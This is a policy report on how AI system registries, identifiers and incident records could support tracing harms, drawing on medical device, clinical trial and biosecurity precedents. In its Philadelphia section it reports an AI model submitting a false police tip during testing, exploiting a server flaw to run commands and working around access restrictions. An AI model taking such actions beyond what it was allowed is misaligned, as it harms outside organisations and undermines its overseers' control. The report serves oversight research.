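Suppose Norvale stops a tenant's housing benefit in March because ClaimSort scored the claim at 91, and the tenant complains in September. The investigator needs a stable identifier for ClaimSort, a code that belongs to this product alone and stays the same if the product's name or owner changes. The city's letter should also include the code so that the tenant can look it up.

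The investigator then has to establish which version was running in March. If Norvale installed version 2.4 in June, the current software might give the same claim a score of 40, leading the investigator to wrongly clear the system. A dated version history prevents that mistake. When a system runs on another company's model, the history has to include the model too, since the supplier may switch models without anyone in the benefits office noticing.

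Several organisations may share responsibility. Norvale chose to investigate scores above 80, while Ostler Analytics built the scoring tool. If Ostler used Kestrel 4 to read tenants' letters, Northlight would also be involved. A badly chosen cut-off affects one city, but an error in Kestrel 4 could affect thousands of products. The investigator therefore needs to know the whole supply chain to decide whom to warn.

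Incident reports also have to include the same identifier as the registry entry. Otherwise, three towns might each receive a complaint about "the benefits computer" without anyone realising that all three bought ClaimSort.

Existing registries omit several details needed to trace an incident. Few name an outside supplier, and the EU database does not have to list private deployers or the underlying model. It will give each high-risk system a reference for tracing, but it has no separate field for the version and no field for incidents. Providers will report serious incidents to national regulators, so the public could not tell from an entry whether the system had ever gone wrong.

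### Incident databases without identifiers

The AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor are public collections that try to record AI harms, but they have no shared code for identifying the systems involved. *Enhancing trust in artificial intelligence through increased transparency*, a discussion paper by Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada for a consultation in summer 2026, compares how they work. Members of the public submit cases to the AI Incident Database, and an editor has to approve each one. The OECD's monitor uses large language models to classify news articles and merge those about the same event. The department expects better information from the database and wider coverage from the monitor. Both miss any harm that nobody has reported publicly.

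Entry 1499 in the AI Incident Database shows the limits of what editors can identify. It concerns false or misleading information in a legal dispute, is dated 6 May 2026 and draws on two reports. It names Anthropic as the alleged developer and a law firm as an alleged deployer, and lists the systems involved as "Claude Console and Large language models". The entry number lets people cite the incident reliably, but the entry gives no product code or version, and "Large language models" is too broad to identify a particular system. An engineer at Anthropic would need the law firm's account records to find out which model produced the text.

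These collections are still useful for spotting recurring kinds of harm, but much less useful for deciding whether one product is worse than another, because famous products attract more news coverage.

Better reports would have to come from the organisations involved. According to the Canadian department, whoever operates a system is often the first to see an incident, while the developer may be better placed to find the cause and fix it everywhere the system is used. A shared identifier would let a regulator match their reports. But neither has much reason to report an incident, since doing so can expose a company to lawsuits. Aviation deals with this through voluntary, confidential reports that shield the people who file them from most liability.

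Governments could also record their own errors. Tsipursky (2026) argues in *Central Europe's AI Rollout Needs a Public Error Register* that the EU's new labels for AI do not show citizens whether a system relied on outdated information or passed a mistake to another agency. Mistakes passed between agencies are especially hard to trace because the office that makes the harmful decision may not know that an AI system supplied the data.

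### How medical devices do it

American medical device records have most of the links that AI registries lack. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes a list of authorised devices that use AI, which had more than 1,200 entries by mid-2025. Each entry gives the device, the company, the date of the FDA's decision and the application number. The list is incomplete because the FDA identifies devices mainly by searching their public summaries for AI-related terms.

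Most medical devices sold in the United States also carry a unique device identifier. One part of the identifier shows the maker and model, and anyone can look it up in a public database. The other part gives the batch, the serial number or, for software, the version. A program that doctors download must display its identifier on screen, for example in an "About" window.

Manufacturers generally have 30 days to tell the FDA when a medical device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that could cause one. Hospitals also have to report such deaths and serious injuries. The agency publishes these reports with patients' details removed and keeps a separate public database of recalls.

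| What an investigator needs | US medical devices | EU database of high-risk AI |
|---|---|---|
| Stable identifier | On the label or screen | A reference in the entry |
| Version | Part of the identifier, for software | No separate field |
| Provider | Public | Public, except for police and border systems |
| Deployer | Usually in the hospital's own records | Public authorities only |
| Incident reports | Public database | Sent to national regulators |
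| Recalls | Public database with reasons | A status field |

Researchers have linked these sources without needing permission. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, searched for recalls of 950 devices on the FDA's list. They found 182 recalls, involving 60 devices. Errors in diagnosis or measurement were the most common cause, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Devices whose makers had reported no clinical validation were more likely to be recalled.

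This doesn't prove that skipping validation caused the recalls, since the two groups of devices may differ in other ways. The FDA lists whole products, such as scanners, so a recall may concern a part that has nothing to do with AI. Devices authorised in late 2024 also had little time to fail.

In *A General Framework for Governing Marketed AI/ML Medical Devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) linked 823 devices cleared between 2010 and 2023 to 943 injury and malfunction reports. Fewer than five devices accounted for over 98% of the reports. Some problems with the other devices probably went unreported. A radiologist who notices that the software has missed a tumour may correct the diagnosis without reporting the error, and the reporting form suits a broken part better than an algorithm that has slowly become less accurate as the patients changed. The FDA warns against calculating rates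 of harm from the reports because many incidents go unreported and nobody knows how often doctors use each device.

Records are hard to link precisely even in this system, because the FDA's AI list gives application numbers instead of device identifiers, and one application can cover several models and many software versions. Researchers can therefore connect a recall to a product family more easily than to the version that failed. An AI registry could avoid this problem with little effort by using the same identifying code in its entries, incident reports and recall notices from the start.

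### The false tip in Philadelphia

At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) quotes the message, which described a made-up sighting of "someone matching the description" near a street named on the page. Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected webpages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The company had told it not to log in, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not forbidden it to send forms.

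The tip went to spam and never reached a detective. Anthropic discovered it on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, 81 days after the model sent it. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

A registry of deployed systems would not have covered this episode. A registry of models would have listed Claude Haiku 4.5, which was commercially available, but the system that sent it to random webpages was Anthropic's own and had no customers. An entry for the commercial product would not have included that system's instructions, which lacked a rule about forms. The incident also falls well short of the critical safety incidents that California and New York require companies to report.

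Anthropic could easily trace the tip once it noticed it, because it had run the model itself, but noticing took 72 of the 81 days. The record most likely to have shortened that delay is a log that flags every form a model sends to an outside website, with a person checking the flags each day. A registry could ask providers what they monitor and how often they review it, as McKernon and colleagues propose for models after release. Asking the same about tests would have given a regulator a chance to spot the gap in monitoring, though it would not have caught this tip.

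The police would have benefited most from a label on the tip itself, stating that an AI agent had sent it and whom to contact. The website could then have rejected the tip automatically or alerted somebody that night. Publishing an emergency contact for Anthropic in a registry would not have helped by itself, because the police did not know they had anything to report. A legal deadline would probably have done more than any registry field to shorten the remaining nine days, between discovery and notification.

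The tip was one of several incidents described in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In others, Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, or worked around a restriction to reach data behind a fee or an access token. Anthropic states that the cases had minimal impact and that it notified each government agency involved. It does not name the affected organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Naming them would be a real hazard, because an attacker could try the same flaw on a named server. But without the names, outsiders can't check Anthropic's judgement that little harm resulted. If each case had a dated incident number, and the organisation's name were restricted until it had repaired the flaw, a regulator or later researcher could match Anthropic's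 account with the victim's.

### Identifying agents on other people's websites

An AI agent carries out a task by taking actions, such as browsing, buying or sending messages, with little human involvement. Incidents involving agents are harder to trace because the people affected may have no relationship with the company that runs the agent. Unlike Norvale, which chose ClaimSort, the Philadelphia police had not chosen to deal with Claude.

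A registry entry describes a product, but an investigator looking into an agent's actions needs to know which run was responsible. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) compare this to the difference between an aircraft type and the tail number on one Boeing 747. They propose an identifier for each "instance", roughly one user's session with one system. The identifier would include or link to the system card, any safety certificates, past incidents, and other instances that the agent started or that started it. If an agent launched a hundred copies to write to a hundred voters, an investigator with one of the messages could trace it back to the original agent.

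Existing codes only partly help trace incidents. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) notes that the internet address an incident came from could help attribute it, as could the access tokens that programs present to online services. But an address may not single out one agent. A token usually identifies a user or device at a single service, Chan and colleagues point out, so it won't link what an agent did at a bank to what it did at an airline.

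Any identifier has to resist forgery. An attacker might alter it in transit, invent one in a reputable company's name, or copy a genuine one onto a different agent. A digital signature prevents an attacker from inventing one, because only the company has the secret key that produces the signature, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. Copying is harder to stop because the identifier has to be tied to what the agent sends.

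Identifiers also create hazards. Someone who can recognise a particular agent can target it, for instance by tricking it into transferring its user's money. A permanent identifier might also reveal what a private individual has been doing online. Chan and colleagues would therefore split the information, as in a split registry entry, so that a website might see the deployer's name while only the authorities could learn the user's. They recommend limited trials, mainly where agents handle money or contact people, and would not exclude agents that lack identifiers.

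*Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) goes further and proposes giving every agent a permanent identifier, a tamper-evident record of its significant actions and a named human owner who is accountable for it. A named owner would help the victim of an incident more than a technical identifier would, provided that the owner has the authority to stop the agent and is not just someone for the company to blame.

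Few companies do anything of the kind. Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Agent Index*, built the first public database of deployed agents. For its successor, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, recorded 45 fields for each of 30 widely used agents, based on public documents and companies' corrections up to the end of 2025. These were their findings on how agents identify themselves:

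- 21 had no documented practice of disclosing by default that they were AI.
- Seven published both a stable name that they send to websites and the internet addresses they use, so that a site could check one against the other.
- Six presented themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser on a home or local connection.
- One, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, signed its requests cryptographically.

Companies have a commercial reason not to identify their agents, because a website that can recognise an agent can block it. Amazon threatened Perplexity, an AI search company, with legal action because Perplexity's browser agent did not identify itself. Perplexity argues that such agents act for a person much as a human assistant would. Voluntary identification will probably remain patchy while agents that identify themselves risk being blocked and disguised ones get through.

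The index would not have helped in Philadelphia, since it leaves out products that companies use only internally. But it shows how complicated the chain of responsibility has become. With HubSpot's agent builder, for instance, HubSpot supplies the platform, OpenAI supplies the model, and a business customer sets up the agent. Staufer and colleagues found that neither the platform provider nor the customer can fully see or control the other's part. A registry that listed only HubSpot would miss a customer whose settings caused an error.

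Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Have your say on advancing AI transparency in Canada* (2026) invited public comments between 23 July and 23 September on five subjects, including ways to track serious incidents and the activity of AI agents. The discussion paper gives the example of a shopper who tells an agent to reorder a household item every month. The agent buys twelve packages instead of one package of twelve, and it is unclear whether the shopper, the business running the agent or its developer should pay. A log of the instruction and the purchase would show what happened but would not determine who was liable.

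The department asks who should disclose the use of agents and what they should record, but proposes no answer. It describes activity logs and verifiable credentials for agents as "not yet mature". *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) had reached much the same view the previous November, citing the cost, the difficulty of fitting identifiers into existing systems and the risk of tampering. Unsupervised agents pose a further problem. Almost anyone can now download and adapt an open-source agent, and someone who does so to commit fraud will not give it an honest identifier.

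### What researchers need to see

The medical device studies depended on public data, so neither team had to persuade the FDA or a manufacturer that its question was worth asking, and critics can repeat their searches. Public data matters most for research that might embarrass the people who would otherwise decide whether to grant access, such as a study of which companies' products fail most or which ministries leave systems out of a registry.

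Closing part of an incident record can mislead people who rely on the public part. In 2019 Christina Jewett of Kaiser Health News reported that the FDA had for years let makers of certain devices file summaries of problems outside its public database. In 2016 that database showed fewer than a hundred reports of trouble with surgical staplers, while nearly 10,000 malfunction reports went into the hidden one. Surgeons who checked the public figures were badly misled. The agency ended the programme and released data on 5.7 million incidents.

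A public registry would also make it easier to study how much products depend on the same few models. Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all of their 30 agents relied on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, so a fault in one family could affect many agents. They had to piece this together from companies' websites. When they asked the companies to check the results, 23% responded in some form, and only four provided substantive comments. They found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety fields. Their notation is worth copying because it distinguishes "none found", meaning they saw no information, from "none", meaning they had confirmed that a feature was absent.

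Names, identifiers, suppliers, underlying models, dated version histories and incident summaries would be enough for most incident tracing and research. These details seldom reveal a dangerous capability. An attacker could match current version numbers with known flaws, so the registry could wait to publish each number until the deployer has replaced that version.

Other research could use vetted access. A researcher studying why ClaimSort flags some families more often needs individual claims, which Norvale should never put online. Records of an agent's actions may contain passwords and private messages. A study of whether filters like Kestrel 4's are improving might need the successful attacks, and one on dangerous biology might need exact test scores. Approved researchers could work with such material on a secure system and publish only totals. For some questions, the agency could run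 the researcher's code and return the results, so that no outsider handles the records.

Without usage figures, researchers can count incidents but cannot calculate a rate, a problem that weakens the FDA's reports. Companies, however, may regard the exact numbers as commercial secrets. A registry could publish broad bands, such as 10,000 to 100,000 decisions a year, and give the precise figures to vetted researchers. The bands would be enough to tell whether ten complaints came from a rarely used tool or from one that handles half the country's claims.

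## Lessons from clinical trial registries

Congress first required American researchers to register some clinical trials in 1997, more than twenty years before Amsterdam and Helsinki listed their algorithms. Trial registries therefore provide a much longer record of whether disclosure changes behaviour, how many organisations comply and whether publication hurts the companies involved.

### Missing trials and changed outcomes

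Before registries, companies and researchers could wait until a trial had ended to decide whether to publish it and which results to emphasise. A company could run six trials of a useless drug, publish only the two that went well by luck, and mislead doctors without falsifying any data. It could also measure many outcomes and present the best one as the outcome it had planned to test. If a useless drug has a 5% chance of seeming to work on any one measure, it has a 64% chance of seeming to work on at least one of twenty unrelated measures.

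A company seeking approval for a drug has to give the FDA its trial plans in advance and its results afterwards, so the FDA's files can be used to check which results went unpublished or were misreported. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner et al., 2008) compared the files on 74 trials of 12 antidepressants with the matching journal articles. The FDA had judged 38 trials positive, and all but one of these were published. Of the 36 with negative or questionable results, 22 were not published, 11 were published in articles that made them look positive, and three were published in line with the FDA's judgment. As a result, 94% of the published trials appeared positive, whereas the FDA had judged 51% of all the trials positive. The articles also overstated the drugs' effect by about a third.

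Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had held papers back or journals had rejected them. *Hiding negative trials by pooling them* reports that 23 of the 32 missing trials, those without an article of their own, had appeared in articles that combined several trials, but these articles seldom gave each trial's result on its original question.

The FDA knew about the failures throughout, but this did little to help doctors who relied on the journals. Confidential AI registries have the same problem, since officials could know Kestrel 4's test results while its customers read only Northlight's marketing.

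The best-known case of changed outcomes is Study 329, a trial of the antidepressant paroxetine (sold as Paxil) in 12- to 18-year-olds. A 2001 journal article on the trial reported that the drug was safe and effective. The trial's plan had named two main outcomes and six secondary ones, and paroxetine did no better than a placebo on any of the eight. The article emphasised measures that the researchers had added later. An internal company document from 1998, later leaked, had advised managing the release of disappointing results to limit the commercial damage.

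New York's attorney general sued GlaxoSmithKline, the maker of paroxetine, in June 2004. The suit alleged that the company had run at least five studies of the drug in young people and released only one, according to Fox News' *GlaxoSmithKline settles Paxil related suit*. The company called the charges unfounded but settled for $2.5 million and agreed to publish summaries of all its studies since December 2000, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Glaxo to Disclose All Drug Studies*. It had to maintain this online registry for ten years and post results within ten months of a drug's first sale, according to the Canadian medical journal CMAJ (2004).

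Correcting the published record took far longer. A 2015 reanalysis found paroxetine "ineffective and unsafe" for adolescents, but the journal did not attach its first warning to the 2001 article until September 2025, according to Retraction Watch's *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher* (2025). By then, other papers had cited the article 451 times. A judge has since dismissed a lawsuit seeking the article's retraction, according to Retraction Watch's *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’*.

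### How registration became compulsory

The 1997 law covered trials of treatments for serious or life-threatening conditions. The public registry it created, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000, but many companies were slow to use it. Sim and Detmer (2005) observed in *Beyond Trial Registration* that compliance was incomplete even where the law required registration.

Medical journals had more success in getting trials registered. In 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose members included the *Lancet* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*, announced that they would publish a trial only if its researchers had registered it before enrolling the first patient. The rule took effect in July 2005, and the number of registered trials rose by 73% in five months.

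Journal editors' threat to reject unregistered trials worked because nobody knows at the start whether a trial will succeed. A company that wants to publish its successes therefore has to register every trial, including those it will later wish it had not disclosed. The rule was also easy to enforce, since an editor only had to ask for a registration number and check its date.

In 2007 Congress required sponsors to register most drug and device trials beyond the earliest stages and to post results, generally within a year of collecting the last data on the main outcome. At first, sponsors had to post results only for products that the FDA had approved for some use. A federal rule that took effect in January 2017 extended this requirement to unapproved products and defined more precisely which trials it covered. In February 2020 a federal court ruled that sponsors also had to post results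 from many older trials, according to *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov*.

Unlike the journals' rule, the law allows registration up to 21 days after the first patient enrols. ClinicalTrials.gov listed more than 500,000 studies by July 2024, but *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results* explains that the law does not apply to most of them. The ones it leaves out include observational studies, trials of behavioural treatments and the first small safety trials of new drugs.

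### What registration achieved

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large heart research trials of drugs and dietary supplements that the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute had funded since 1970. Seventeen of the 30 trials published before 2000 showed a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with two of the 25 published later. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publishing them, and none of the earlier ones.

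Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other measure of heart health. If researchers had been free to choose the main outcome after seeing the results, they could have claimed success in nearly half of the trials, and the drop after 2000 might have been much smaller.

Registration may not have caused the drop. The registered trials were also the recent ones, so anything else that changed around 2000 could have caused it. Ordinary heart care had improved, which left new treatments less to add, and the institute had begun to take a larger part in designing trials. Kaplan and Irvin ruled out some other explanations, such as a switch from placebos to tougher comparisons, but they state that their study cannot establish a cause.

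A further difficulty is that 18 of the 25 registered trials in their tables were first funded before 2000, when the registry opened. Registration could not have held these researchers to a plan from the start, though it could have discouraged them from switching outcomes at the end. Very large trials often find no benefit in any case. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* found that 33 of 120 such trials significantly favoured the treatment on the main outcome.

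Antidepressants allow a more direct comparison, because the FDA's files show what each article should have reported. In a follow-up to an earlier study of older drugs, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) examined 30 trials of four antidepressants approved between 2008 and 2013. Companies had openly reported 47% of the trials that the FDA did not consider positive, up from 11% for the older drugs (on a slightly revised count). Published results still overstated the drugs' effect, but by half as much as for the older drugs.

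In the follow-up, eight of the 15 unsuccessful trials had a registry number. Companies openly reported six of those eight, but only one of the seven without a number. However, five of those seven tested the same drug, vilazodone, so the difference may be due more to that drug's history than to registration. Turner and colleagues think the new rules played a major part in the overall improvement but concede that lawsuits and bad publicity might have led to much of it anyway.

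Registration has been less effective at stopping researchers from changing outcomes. In *Comparison of Registered and Published Primary Outcomes in Randomized Controlled Trials*, Mathieu, Boutron and colleagues (2009) checked 323 published trials. Only 147 had a clear main outcome registered before the trial ended, and in 46 of those the published main outcome differed from the registered one. The effect of the change was clear in 23 of the 46, and in 19 of those 23 it favoured a statistically significant result.

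A registry exposes outcome switching only when somebody checks for it. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, compared 67 new trials in five leading medical journals with their registered or published plans. They found problems that needed correcting in 58 trials and wrote to the journals about each. The journals published only 23 of the letters, although all five had endorsed guidelines against undeclared changes.

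### Late results and rare penalties

*Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) identified 4,209 trials whose results were due under the 2007 law and the 2017 rule. Sponsors had posted results on time for 41% of these trials, and either on time or late for 64%. Companies did considerably better than universities and other non-commercial sponsors.

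Reporting looks only a little better in 2026. An internal FDA analysis found no results for 29.6% of the trials that were very likely required to report them. On 30 March the agency sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about over 3,000 trials. Some of those trials may have been compliant, since Citeline's *The FDA and trial results* describes the reminders as a blanket mailing that does not establish a violation. DeVito and colleagues also used a different method to produce the older figures, so the apparent improvement in reporting from 64% to about 70% is uncertain.

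Universities have particular trouble registering trials and reporting results. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* covers 1,091 trials that reached their main endpoint between 2014 and 2017. Researchers had registered 64% in advance and posted results in the registry for 46%, though the legal requirements did not apply to many of these trials. Within five years, they had made results public for 81% of the trials through the registry, journal articles or conference reports.

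Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, accused companies of suppressing unfavourable results. In *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t* (2026), Wicks and Clissold, two lawyers who advise such companies, attribute most failures to report to missed deadlines, staff turnover and confusion about who was responsible. Their clients benefit from that explanation, but the universities' poor record of reporting supports it, because a university usually has less money at stake in a drug than the drug's maker does.

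The law allows fines of up to $10,000 a day, but the FDA has hardly used its powers. Wicks and Clissold report that by April 2026 it had sent 232 preliminary warnings since 2013 and eight formal notices since 2021. In July, the FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* enforcement list showed no fines for any of the eight notices. Turner and colleagues estimate that the government could have collected more than $5 billion in fines by 2021.

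UAEM, a campaign group for access to medicines, found that formal notices usually brought in the missing results when the FDA sent them. The group asked the agency to publish its preliminary warnings and impose fines. The FDA agreed to publish the warnings but would not commit to fines, according to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*.

Outsiders have partly filled the gap. Researchers at Oxford built a public website that lists overdue trials by sponsor, and UAEM's *FDAAA 801 Compliance Outreach and Impact Analysis* describes how campaigners used it to press 39 sponsors with poor records. Compliance among them rose, but there was no comparison group, so some of the rise could have happened anyway. The campaign was possible because a trial's entry gives its completion date, so anyone can calculate when results are due. AI registries have no equivalent, so the Dutch auditors had to ask each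 organisation what it used.

Regulators have become more active this autumn. In October, the FDA sent noncompliance letters to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex (Russo, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data reporting*, 2026). The European Medicines Agency has also begun enforcing the disclosure of results (GMJ News, *European regulators move to enforce clinical trial transparency rules*, 2026).

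### What companies feared

Drug companies broadly accepted registration, but when the World Health Organization drew up a standard entry of 20 fields, they wanted to delay publishing five of them: the scientific title, the treatment, the planned number of patients, and the main and secondary outcomes. They feared that rivals would learn what they were testing and why. But without those fields outsiders could not tell whether a trial's outcome measures had changed, and in 2006 the organisation decided that all 20 should be public from the start.

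American law gives device makers more protection. The maker of a device that the FDA has never approved or cleared must still register its trial on time, but ClinicalTrials.gov publishes the registration only after approval or clearance, within 30 days, unless the maker agrees to earlier publication. A company seeking a product's first approval can also apply to postpone reporting the trial's results for up to two years.

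This arrangement resembles a split entry whose restricted part has a release date. The government holds the original plan, so a device maker cannot quietly rewrite it after seeing the results. But until publication, patients and independent researchers cannot tell that the trial exists.

There is little evidence of competitive harm since then. GlaxoSmithKline's settlement required more disclosure than the American drug industry association wanted, particularly of early research, according to Pink Sheet's *Paxil Settlement Requires Disclosure Of Early Phase Research*. The company has remained one of the world's largest drug makers, but this is weak evidence that disclosure is harmless, because a big company can survive losses that might bankrupt a small one. Nobody has a good count of the projects that companies never started because they would have had to disclose them.

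Joshua Krieger (2021), in *Trials and Terminations*, found that drug companies became more than twice as likely to abandon a project after a competitor failed with the same kind of drug for the same disease. Krieger studied news of failures in general, not just news from the registry. Such news can spare patients a pointless trial and save the second company money, so information that helps a competitor doesn't always harm the public. The balance of benefit and harm may be worse for frontier AI, because a rival that learns how Northlight trained Kestrel 4 might build a dangerous model sooner.

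Disclosure is also disputed for documents outside trial registries. The RAPS article *Expert: FDA’s real-time release of CRLs may violate law* reports that Eva Temkin, a lawyer, argued in June 2026 that the FDA was breaking its own rules by publishing letters that explain why it has not approved a drug. She also argued that publishing them could make the FDA's discussions with companies harder.

### Registering AI tests in advance

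Trial registration works by fixing a plan before anyone knows the result. An entry for ClaimSort would instead describe software that is already scoring claims, and Norvale would have to revise it honestly whenever the supplier changed the product. The entry could stop the city from choosing the measure of success it prefers after the fact only if the city also promised something checkable, such as an audit of false alarms every June by a stated method. Readers could then notice a missing audit as easily as an overdue trial result.

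Capability tests are a closer match to clinical trials. A company can test a model in many ways, and for dangerous capabilities it may prefer a low score, which it can get by asking fewer times or prompting less skilfully. Suppose Northlight had registered its laboratory-planning test before running it, including the number of novices, the fact that safeguards were switched off, and a rule that any score above 50% would delay the release. If Northlight had then raised the limit to 60% after the novices scored 55%, people with access to the plan would have noticed.

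Several recent proposals apply preregistration to AI testing. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) recommends that developers register the categories of harm, the sampling method, the lowest failure rate the test should detect and the decision criteria before they decide whether to deploy a model. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting AI tests, asks whether the designers published a dated plan before they finished building the test, and whether that plan set out which tasks to include or exclude.

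Other proposals would send plans to the authorities. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) would make high-risk organisations register their research plans with officials, who could partly automate the screening. It cites the FDA's review of clinical trials as a precedent, but acknowledges that the later effects of research are hard to predict. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would have companies notify the government before training a frontier model. The government could later require a risk assessment that includes the company's plans for testing the model.

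Researchers have already tried advance registration on a small scale. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) tested its method on 14 existing language models, registered the full protocol on 25 March 2026, and then applied it to six models released later. The researchers could not have adjusted the protocol to suit models they had never seen. In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026), the researchers locked the whole specification before collecting any data. Their software also checked the model's exact version after every request and stopped if it had changed, a precaution that drug trials rarely need but AI tests often do.

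A company testing its own AI model could cheat more easily than a drug maker, by running the test, seeing the score and registering the plan the next day. A drug trial takes months or years and involves hospitals, ethics committees and patients, who would notice if it began before registration. Registering the plan before training ends would help, as would leaving the final test to an outside evaluator who has not seen earlier results.

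AI companies also need journals less than medical researchers do, but large customers could apply similar pressure. Governments, for example, could refuse to buy any model whose safety tests had no dated plan. These customers would have to demand results too, because trial registries filled up quickly once journals required registration, but nearly a third of the results due are still missing.

Publishing full plans is riskier for AI tests than for drug trials. Details of an antidepressant trial rarely help anyone cause harm, so companies' objections were almost entirely commercial, and the journal editors could demand every field without worrying about attackers. A detailed plan for testing Kestrel 4, however, might list the hardest steps in making a pathogen, or give Northlight's engineers the exact questions to train the model on. The public record could instead contain the type of test,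 the pass mark, the due date and a hash of the full plan, while the outside evaluator keeps the questions.

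## Lessons from disputes over publishing dangerous biology

Biologists who study dangerous pathogens have had to ask whether a published fact could help somebody start an epidemic. That concern is much closer to the worry about Kestrel 4's laboratory-planning score than drug companies' fear that a registry entry would help a rival. Three times between 2011 and 2018, biologists and journals argued over how much of a finding to print. In 2025, a presidential order called for a public list of the riskiest American research.

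### The bird flu papers

H5N1 is a bird flu that rarely infects people, but by 2011 it had killed more than half of those with confirmed infections. It did not pass easily from person to person. Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, wanted to know whether it could gain that ability. Each produced a modified virus that spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-ins for humans in flu research. Fouchier announced the result at a conference in Malta in September 2011.

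The US government, which had funded both projects, sent the papers to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an independent committee that advises on biology that could be misused. The papers had been submitted to *Science* and *Nature* in October, according to a press statement from NSABB (2012). In December the board unanimously advised the journals to publish the general conclusions but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the work. The methods sections worried the board most, according to the medical news site MDedge. CIDRAP's *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript* reports that the board feared somebody could use the data to make and release a highly dangerous virus.

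Many flu scientists opposed the redactions. Kawaoka argued in *Nature* that H5N1 was already circulating and could evolve the same ability in nature, so laboratories tracking it in poultry needed to know which genetic changes to look for. Others doubted that redaction would work, since reviewers and colleagues had already seen the papers and a skilled virologist might guess much of what was removed.

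In January 2012 flu researchers voluntarily stopped this kind of experiment for a planned 60 days, but Yandell, in *Regulating Dangerous Research*, records that the pause lasted until January 2013. Participants at a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012, mostly flu specialists, preferred to delay the papers and then publish them in full.

The board met again on 29 and 30 March to consider revised versions. According to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), it voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 for publishing Fouchier's after further revision. Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *NIH Statement* (2012) lists what the board had considered since December: clarifications in the papers, advice from more flu experts, unpublished data on the virus in the wild, and security information. The majority concluded that the revised papers would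 not immediately enable misuse, that knowledge of the mutations could improve surveillance, and that preparing for a pandemic depended on countries sharing information freely.

Fouchier had publicly described the virus as among the most dangerous anyone could make. The revised paper clarified that the airborne virus had not killed the ferrets, according to CIDRAP's *Major players weigh implications of NSABB H5N1 reversal*. For months, the public had known the summary but not the details that made it less frightening.

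Michael Osterholm, a board member who voted against Fouchier's paper, complained in a letter that the organisers' choice of speakers and agenda had made the outcome likely. (Osterholm also directs CIDRAP, the University of Minnesota centre whose news service covered the dispute.) The government accepted the board's advice on 20 April. Kawaoka's paper appeared in May and Fouchier's in June.

Nobody is known to have misused either paper. That is weak evidence about whether the board was right in December or in March, because very few people have both the skill and the desire to start a pandemic, and a failed attempt might never be discovered.

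### Why nobody could share the withheld details

In its December advice, the board assumed that scientists and health officials with a good reason to see the full papers could still get them. *Science* said its decision would depend heavily on whether the government produced a written plan for giving them access. Officials tried for three months and failed, so in March the board had to choose between publishing everything and keeping the details from nearly everyone.

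Under a presidential directive from 1985, the US government either classifies federally funded basic research or leaves it unrestricted. Classifying the H5N1 papers would have shut out most of the world's flu laboratories, including those in the Asian countries where the virus was common, and would not have restricted the copies in Rotterdam.

Export law made informal sharing risky. American rules exempt research that scientists intend to publish openly, but a paper with its methods removed might lose that exemption. Anyone who then sent the methods to a colleague in Vietnam, or showed them to a foreign scientist working in an American laboratory, might need a licence. The Dutch government also applied export rules, requiring Fouchier to apply for a licence before sending the revised paper to *Science*. It granted the licence in April.

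Freedom of information law created the opposite problem, because if a federal agency kept the full papers for distribution, anyone could request them, and no exemption clearly covered unclassified science of this sort.

Officials also had to decide who would qualify. A list limited to a few famous laboratories would have left out the veterinary services most likely to encounter the virus first, while a list of several hundred people would have leaked. Poorer countries had reason to object to an American list because they had been supplying virus samples to international laboratories. In 2007, Indonesia had stopped sending most of its samples in protest, because companies in rich countries were using them to make vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. An agreement reached in 2011 had only just begun to resolve that dispute.

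In its March statement, reproduced in the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *NSABB Policy Update* (2012), the board said that better ways to communicate such research were urgently needed.

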